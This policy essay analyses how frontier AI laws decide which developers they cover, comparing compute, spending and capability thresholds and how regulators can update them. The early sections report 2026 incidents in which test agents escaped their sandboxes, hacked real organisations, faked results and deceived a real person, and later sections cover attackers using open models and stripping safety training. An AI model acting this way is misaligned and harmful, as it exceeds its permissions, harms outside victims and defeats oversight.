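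The agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, nearly ten weeks before a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover their activity. One OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and unapproved internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. A legal duty that applied only when OpenAI released a model would not have helped, because the company had no plans to release this one. The incident is therefore good evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that regulators should look at a firm's internal processes.

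OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, whereas a newer research model stopped when it concluded the same.

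On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta attributed this to a mistake by Irregular, an independent testing company (CTV News, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records a later disclosure that, in a test by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had created false identities to pressure a real person into accepting malicious software. The model was very difficult to redirect, even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people.

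A $500 million revenue test or a $1 billion research-spending test would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the state compute thresholds probably would too. The incidents therefore support regulating the leading firms, but they are not strong evidence for one way of identifying those firms over another. The reported harm was also far below what the state laws define as a catastrophic risk.

### Bias in the record

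Large firms test their models more often, so they have more opportunities to discover an accident. Anthropic found six such runs, about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same independent risk, a small laboratory that ran 1,000 similar tests would have about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one. The victims may not notice either. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the activity.

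Several of the cases also involve the same contractor, Irregular. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached outside organisations during its tests. This OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. A fault in one contractor's testing arrangements could therefore cause incidents at three leading firms, but not at a small developer that did not use Irregular.

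METR, which evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents show that the problem recurs, but not that smaller developers have fewer of them. The leading developers may also have had more incidents than METR documented, because outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

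In October, one security researcher working outside any leading firm's testing programme caused an accident similar to those at the largest laboratories. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the researcher was testing ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, when it left its test environment and took customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company. WorkOS discovered the problem five days after the first confirmed access. The researcher later came forward, and an outside investigator helped to confirm the account. Origo does not name the model behind the tool, so a leading firm may still have supplied it.

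### Misuse of models behind the frontier

Deliberate attacks are stronger evidence against the premise that the leading firms are the main source of risk. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found that attackers, probably one person or a small team, ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained access to or took data from ten of them. Thirteen operations used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and the other 12 used two versions of DeepSeek V4.

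Neither company's models refused the work. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number and range of attacks without making them more complex. This is a clear case of spread risk, because the attackers did harm with familiar techniques and with models months behind the best.

An FBI alert of 13 November described wider misuse of ARTEX, the tool involved in the WorkOS accident. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attackers used it against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors, and it let people with little technical expertise run complex operations. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they took personal information on about 67,000 people. Attackers most often chose Chinese models, partly because these were cheap and showed no obvious safeguards when the work was described as security testing.

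ARTEX connects to models that other companies run, so the FBI's findings do not show that attackers had downloaded the models. A company running a model could cut off such a customer, but if the model's parameters are public, the customer can find another host or run the model on rented chips.

The evidence is weaker for an attack on a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centres and cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that researchers at Malbear Labs found records of an agent that used a DeepSeek model. The agent's output included a claim that it had reached millions of patient records, but Malbear does not say whether its researchers checked this claim with any victim.

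Before these three accounts appeared in November, a wave of software vulnerabilities disclosed in October had already led Lambert (2026) to question his earlier view. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* describes that wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Lambert finds some hope in reports of overworked emergency responders, which he takes as a sign that people are dealing with the problem. He expects the rise in vulnerabilities to level off, but only after a long time.

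A $1 billion spending trigger might have missed the developers of the models used in these attacks. Z.ai's last reported spending on research compute was well below that figure, and DeepSeek was only beginning to raise outside money in 2026. A lower threshold could have covered both companies but not the attackers, so its value would have depended on whether duties on the developers could have made their models harder to misuse.

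### Modified and specialised models

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps less if users can remove that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Another team removed protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. A developer can restrict or withdraw such a service, but it can't control a model after releasing the weights.

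*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that developers of closed models combine safety training with content filters and enforcement of usage policies. Comparable defences for open-weight models are less well studied. Williams and colleagues note that someone who improves a model for a legitimate purpose may unintentionally make it more useful for causing harm. They describe modifiers as ranging from individuals to large corporations, so no threshold based on firm size would cover them all.

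In biology, the coverage window may be shorter than the general lag figures suggest. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites tests that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Answering such questions is much easier than producing a weapon, so the results do not show how many people could produce one with a model's help.

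OpenAI is a leading firm, and a developer-level trigger could have required it to assess gpt-oss-120b before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. If several open-weight models already have the same capability, the marginal risk of one more may be small even when the total risk is large. A law that requires each release to be assessed separately could therefore allow the risk from the spread of such models to grow in small steps.

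A developer can also train a specialised model on biological data without making it good at general tasks. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The state laws have no such lower figure. A spending test does not solve the problem, because a specialised developer might need only a small budget. Even a specialised developer with a large budget could escape Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, which counts only research on models for a wide range of intellectual tasks. The proposal deliberately leaves out narrow systems, but a narrow system could pose the biological risks that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

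### If dangerous capabilities proliferate

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a future in which models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They concede that a law aimed at the leading firms might then be inadequate, but argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced models would pose distinctive risks. Some might be new, such as sophisticated deception of developers during training. Others might be familiar but greater, because a more autonomous model could do more of the work of making a weapon.

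The reply does justify continuing to regulate the leading firms. In the timeline, the spread of capability A does not reduce the risk from capability B, and OpenAI's July incident involved a model that no one outside the company had. OpenAI expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, but by then its next internal model may need supervision for different reasons.

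But the reply does not support the premise that risks arise mainly in the leading firms, because a law can be necessary even if most of the harm comes from people it does not cover. It also does not show that the law should identify the leaders by their spending. A compute threshold would work as well if it covered the same firms, and a spending threshold would fail if a small laboratory were the first to reach a dangerous capability.

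Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have "any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They say legislators could write a second firm-based law if only a manageable number of companies were developing such models, but doubt that the number would stay manageable for long once dangerous capabilities were widespread. Strict controls on who may possess or use a model could threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident in recommending massive investment to make critical infrastructure resilient, including by using frontier models for defence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly concludes that the wider ecosystem has to respond when open-weight models turn out to be unacceptably dangerous after release, because their developers cannot recall them.

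A developer-level trigger could support this remedy by warning defenders early. If the leader had to report a new hacking capability at month 0, software companies would have four to seven months to use the leader's model to look for weaknesses before small developers could match it. The attacks in 2026 suggest that many organisations would not use that time well. In the European case, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent exploited flaws first catalogued in 2013 and 2020, as well as one that the software's maker had fixed in August. An early warning may help even less in biology, where developing, testing and distributing a new vaccine can take longer than the warning period.

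## Triggers that combine tests or are updated

A research-spending test may miss small developers whose models attackers use, and a compute threshold misses capable models that took few operations to train. Legislators can put both tests in one law, as three American states have done, or let a regulator change the test as the technology changes. If a regulator can easily change a trigger, it matters less how long the original figure would have lasted.

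### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

A combined trigger contains two or more tests. The table shows what happens to a developer when a law combines a compute test with a firm-size test.

| Compute test | Firm-size test | Tests joined by "and" | Tests joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Covered | Covered |
| Met | Not met | Not covered | Covered |
| Not met | Met | Not covered | Covered |
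| Not met | Not met | Not covered | Not covered |

A law that joins two tests with "and" covers only developers that meet both, while a law that uses "or" covers developers that meet either. Suppose that each test misses 20 percent of the developers it should cover and wrongly covers 10 percent of the others, and that the errors are independent. Joining the tests with "and" would then miss 36 percent of the intended developers and wrongly cover 1 percent of the others, compared with 4 percent and 19 percent for "or". Real errors overlap, so "or" reduces the number of missed developers by less than this. For example, neither test would cover the firm of thirty people that distilled a leading model.

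As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. If a law joins that threshold to a firm-size test with "and", it misses all of those models too, even if the firm-size test still works perfectly. So if firm-based tests do last longer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan claim, that helps a law keep covering the right developers only when the law uses the firm-based test alone or joins it to the compute threshold with "or". Under "and", a lasting firm-size test can only help keep the wrong developers out.

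California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. If the compute threshold becomes too high, developers below it will avoid those duties, even if the revenue threshold is lowered to zero.

The tests in the EU's law are more like alternatives. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that exceeding 10^25 operations is sufficient for coverage but not necessary, because the Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities or impact.

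### A rich firm with small training runs

The three state laws would not cover a firm that had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if it had $50 billion in revenue and models as good as anyone's. A single past run above that threshold would make it a frontier developer, because the definition includes anyone who has trained such a model.

OpenAI may have come close to this position in August 2025, before any of the laws took effect. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Its ranges for the number of chips and days used to train the older GPT-4.5 imply between 8 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^26 operations, assuming the realistic chip speed used earlier. If the true figure was near the bottom of that range, OpenAI might not have had any released model above the threshold.

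By late 2026, the leading American developers were unlikely to stay below the state compute threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* associates leading models with about 10^27 operations, ten times that threshold. Wealthy developers that trail the leaders are a more realistic example. Alibaba and Xiaomi both have far more than $500 million in revenue, and the smaller Chinese firms Moonshot and DeepSeek have come within months of the leaders with training runs of under 10^25 operations. If Alibaba or Xiaomi trains its models with as little compute, its revenue will not bring it under California's law.

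Changing "and" to "or" would cover them, but it would also cover every retailer and oil company with $500 million in sales. A firm-size test joined by "or" has to measure AI work specifically, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion research-spending test does.

### Other combinations

Anthropic's "Advanced AI Framework" of June 2026 combines a compute test with tests of the developer's size. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test would include an investor-funded laboratory with $20 million in sales and a $2 billion research budget, which the revenue test alone would miss. Because only AI revenue counts, a phone maker's handset sales would not matter. But a developer must also meet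 the compute test, so the framework, like California's law, would miss a rich firm with small training runs.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that both have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $220 million, so nearly every developer will meet the spending test in the year it meets the compute test. The spending test would mainly release developers that trained one large model and then stopped. If computing became much cheaper, it would also exempt some developers still training at that scale.

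California's vetoed SB 1047 combined its tests with "or" at first and with "and" later. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second test was meant to keep the law covering models that reached that performance with less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the second test with the $100 million cost floor and required a model to meet both the compute and cost tests. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the effect as a switch from guarding against under-inclusion to guarding against over-inclusion.

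The Senate's wording would have been hard to apply. If efficiency improved by 3x a year, a model in 2026 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to match one trained with 10^26 in 2024. At 6x a year, it would need only 2.8 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 both fall between those figures, so their developers could not have determined from efficiency estimates whether the law covered them and would have had to rely on benchmarks.

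### Who may change the figure

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, still had the original figure, so the Commission had not moved the threshold by then.

California gave its Department of Technology less authority. The department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but the legislature has to pass them. New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, so if California changed its own, the three states would have different triggers until the other two made the same change.

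The first reviews will show whether the process works. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still listed which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it begins implementation. Singer and his coauthors expect those choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The report also describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about risk for later policy. An overly narrow trigger is hard to notice from that evidence, because developers outside the law do not have to report the incidents that would show it should cover them.

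Arnold and Bernardo give three reasons why legislators hesitate to let an agency update a threshold: companies may not be able to plan, the agency may extend the law far beyond its original purpose, and the agency may lack expertise. They suggest reviews on a fixed schedule, a list of the data and criteria the agency must consider, and enough staff and outside advice. To prevent overreach, they would add a purpose clause that limits future updates. One of their example clauses would let updates cover only models that are the most advanced to date in at least one domain, or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm.

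An agency could use either half of that example, so it remains unclear whether the law is aimed at the leading developers or at a fixed level of danger. If legislators want only one of these, the clause has to specify which. Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exemptions, for instance for a model that has not contributed to a particular risk after months of use. These would let a regulator exempt models that the law covers unnecessarily without changing the threshold.

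Arnold and Bernardo write that SB 1047's final draft had no updating mechanism apart from an adjustment for inflation. But the bill text quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* would have let a state agency replace the compute figures from January 2027. The bill itself fixed the $100 million training-cost floor, so the agency could not have lowered it to cover cheaper models.

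### Legal delays

A US federal agency ordinarily has to publish a proposed rule, take and respond to public comments, and publish a final version before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and a White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. If efficiency improves by 3x a year and a rule takes two years, a threshold that matched a given capability when the agency proposed it will be nine times too high when it takes effect. Congress can shorten the process by statute, and agencies can skip parts of it for good cause.

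Courts also defer less to agencies since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The paper gives the example of a 2010 energy rule that defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, and lost because the court deferred to the agency. Today the court would decide for itself which definition fits the statute better, and a developer could bring the same kind of case against an agency's definition of "frontier model".

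Congress can avoid much of this risk by explicitly authorising an agency to define the term. But an agency allowed to adjust a threshold may not be allowed to change what it measures. For example, an agency with power only over training compute could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 but might not be able to add a test of inference or research spending.

Export controls on supercomputers show why both powers may be necessary. In the 1990s, American rules defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers improved so quickly that the Clinton administration had to keep raising the threshold. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

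### A line that moves with the largest training run

A law could avoid repeated amendments by defining its compute threshold as a fraction of the largest known training run. The AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, as Maldonado notes, but its numerical threshold does not update automatically.

For past years, the table applies a threshold of one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. The Llama figures assume six operations per parameter per token and 15 trillion training tokens.

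| Date | Largest known run, approximately | Line at one-tenth | A model above the line | A model below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | Llama 3.1-70B, 6.3 × 10^24 | Llama 3.1-8B, 7 × 10^23 |
| Mid-2025 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^25 | GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Late 2026 | 10^27 | 10^26 | Leading American models | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 |

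In late 2024 this line would have been half the EU threshold, and by late 2026 it would have risen to the states' threshold of 10^26. A developer whose largest run stayed at 2 × 10^25 operations would have been covered at first and exempt within a year. If the largest runs quadruple each year, a line at one-tenth of the largest run equals the largest run from about 20 months earlier.

When the threshold is a fraction of the largest training run, one company's very large run can exempt its rivals from the law. If the fraction had been one-fifth instead of one-tenth, Grok 4 would have raised the threshold to 10^26 and exempted GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. A regulator could reduce this problem by basing the threshold on the third-largest developer's biggest run, and could announce it each January so that developers know it before they begin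 training. The regulator would also need confidential reports of compute use, because companies often do not publish it.

The 10^26 threshold began as something like a relative test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that when the White House chose the figure in 2023, a model trained with that much compute would have been a significant step beyond existing models. Because legislators fixed the number, a test for the next generation of models became one that a growing number of ordinary models meet each year.

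The paper describes an "epistemic element", a more direct way to cover unfamiliar models. American chemicals law requires a licence to manufacture any substance that is not on a government list of known substances. A frontier AI law could similarly cover models whose abilities regulators did not yet understand, and stop covering them as they became familiar. Someone would still have to decide which models count as understood, perhaps by using compute as a proxy.

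A relative threshold can also work for firms. It could cover any developer that spends at least 5% as much on compute as the largest spender. Based on Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, the cutoff would have been about $340 million in 2024 and $2.5 billion in 2026. This would correct a weakness of the $1 billion test, which covers firms further behind the leaders as the industry's budgets grow. Neither kind of relative threshold suits a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, because a model does not become safer when another developer trains a larger one.

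### Testing capability directly

Maldonado wants Congress to replace fixed compute figures with a definition based on the capabilities that create the risk. CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would write this definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. ARI would start with compute and move to a capability-based definition once CAISI has helped the regulator develop a workable one.

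A capability test would treat a distilled model, a reasoning model and a very large model alike if they could do the same things, and it would not become outdated just because training became more efficient. Its main disadvantage is that developers generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it, so the test comes too late to require, for example, better protection against theft during training. It can still apply before release, but that would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

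A capability test can also discourage a developer from looking for dangerous capabilities. If the law applies once a developer finds that its model can help with a cyberattack, the developer can most easily avoid the law by running few cyber tests. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 partly addressed this by relying on what the developer could reasonably have expected. A law can go further and have someone else do the testing, but it then needs another trigger to determine whose unreleased models the tester may examine. That trigger could be compute, which Heim and Koessler use as a first filter, or a firm's research spending. Arnold and Bernardo also recommend pairing compute with capability tests.

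Such a filter is unnecessary for models that anyone can download. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 without waiting for its developer to meet an American trigger. Capability tests are therefore most practical for the open-weight models that compute and spending tests tend to miss, though people may already have copied a model by the time it is tested.

Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested comparing models by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. Developers would agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Using perplexity could help with the timing, because developers can calculate it throughout a training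 run instead of waiting until the end.

Perplexity follows directly from loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Under the loss formula Gundlach and colleagues use, a run of 10^25 operations gives a perplexity of about 6.3, and ten times as much compute lowers it to about 6.0, so a legal limit would have to distinguish models that differ by only a few percent. Everyone would also need to use the same test text, keep it out of their training data and allow for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't measure how much a model gains from reasoning for longer, which may be why Pachocki includes other measurements.

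Keeping a test secret can make it harder to prepare for, but it also makes it hard for developers to know whether the rules apply to them. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A government could keep the questions secret and still publish who must take the test and what happens if they fail.

### The dispute over a 10^25 line in Congress

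In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a threshold one-tenth of that in the state laws.

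David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued, according to EconoTimes, that the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

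Sacks is right that many more companies can afford a run of this size, at about $22 million, than can compete for the lead. Whether they would have duties depends on the draft including a firm-size test, which is unclear from published accounts. If the draft kept the framework's tests, a start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt however much compute it used. Sacks's objection would then apply mainly to companies that grow past one of those figures. If the draft dropped the tests, the start-up would be covered once it crossed the compute threshold.

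Anthropic's public answer did not address the compute threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied to four criticisms, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. They concerned overriding state laws, the power to block models, how much harm would justify blocking one, and whether the draft reflected the summer's incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

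Most of those criticisms came from people who thought the bill too weak, and their complaint that its rules would be hard to update also matters for its trigger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found the power to make new rules "almost nonexistent" in the draft. He contrasted it with the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July, where that power is very strong. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could introduce stronger rules. If the 10^25 figure is equally hard to change, it could become both too low to single out the leaders and too high to cover efficient models, as its critics fear.

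The second failure is already visible. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took slightly less than 10^25 operations, and attackers used versions of DeepSeek V4 in August and September. Raising the threshold to 10^26, the level the states use, would address much of Sacks's objection but would let more models like these fall below it.

Dario Amodei published further proposals for federal law on 30 November, the day of Sacks's second objection. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he would let the government block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Capability would then trigger the strictest measure, even if a different test decided which developers the law covered. He also wants federal law to set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones. A state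 could then cover developers that an outdated federal trigger had missed, without waiting for Congress to amend the federal law.
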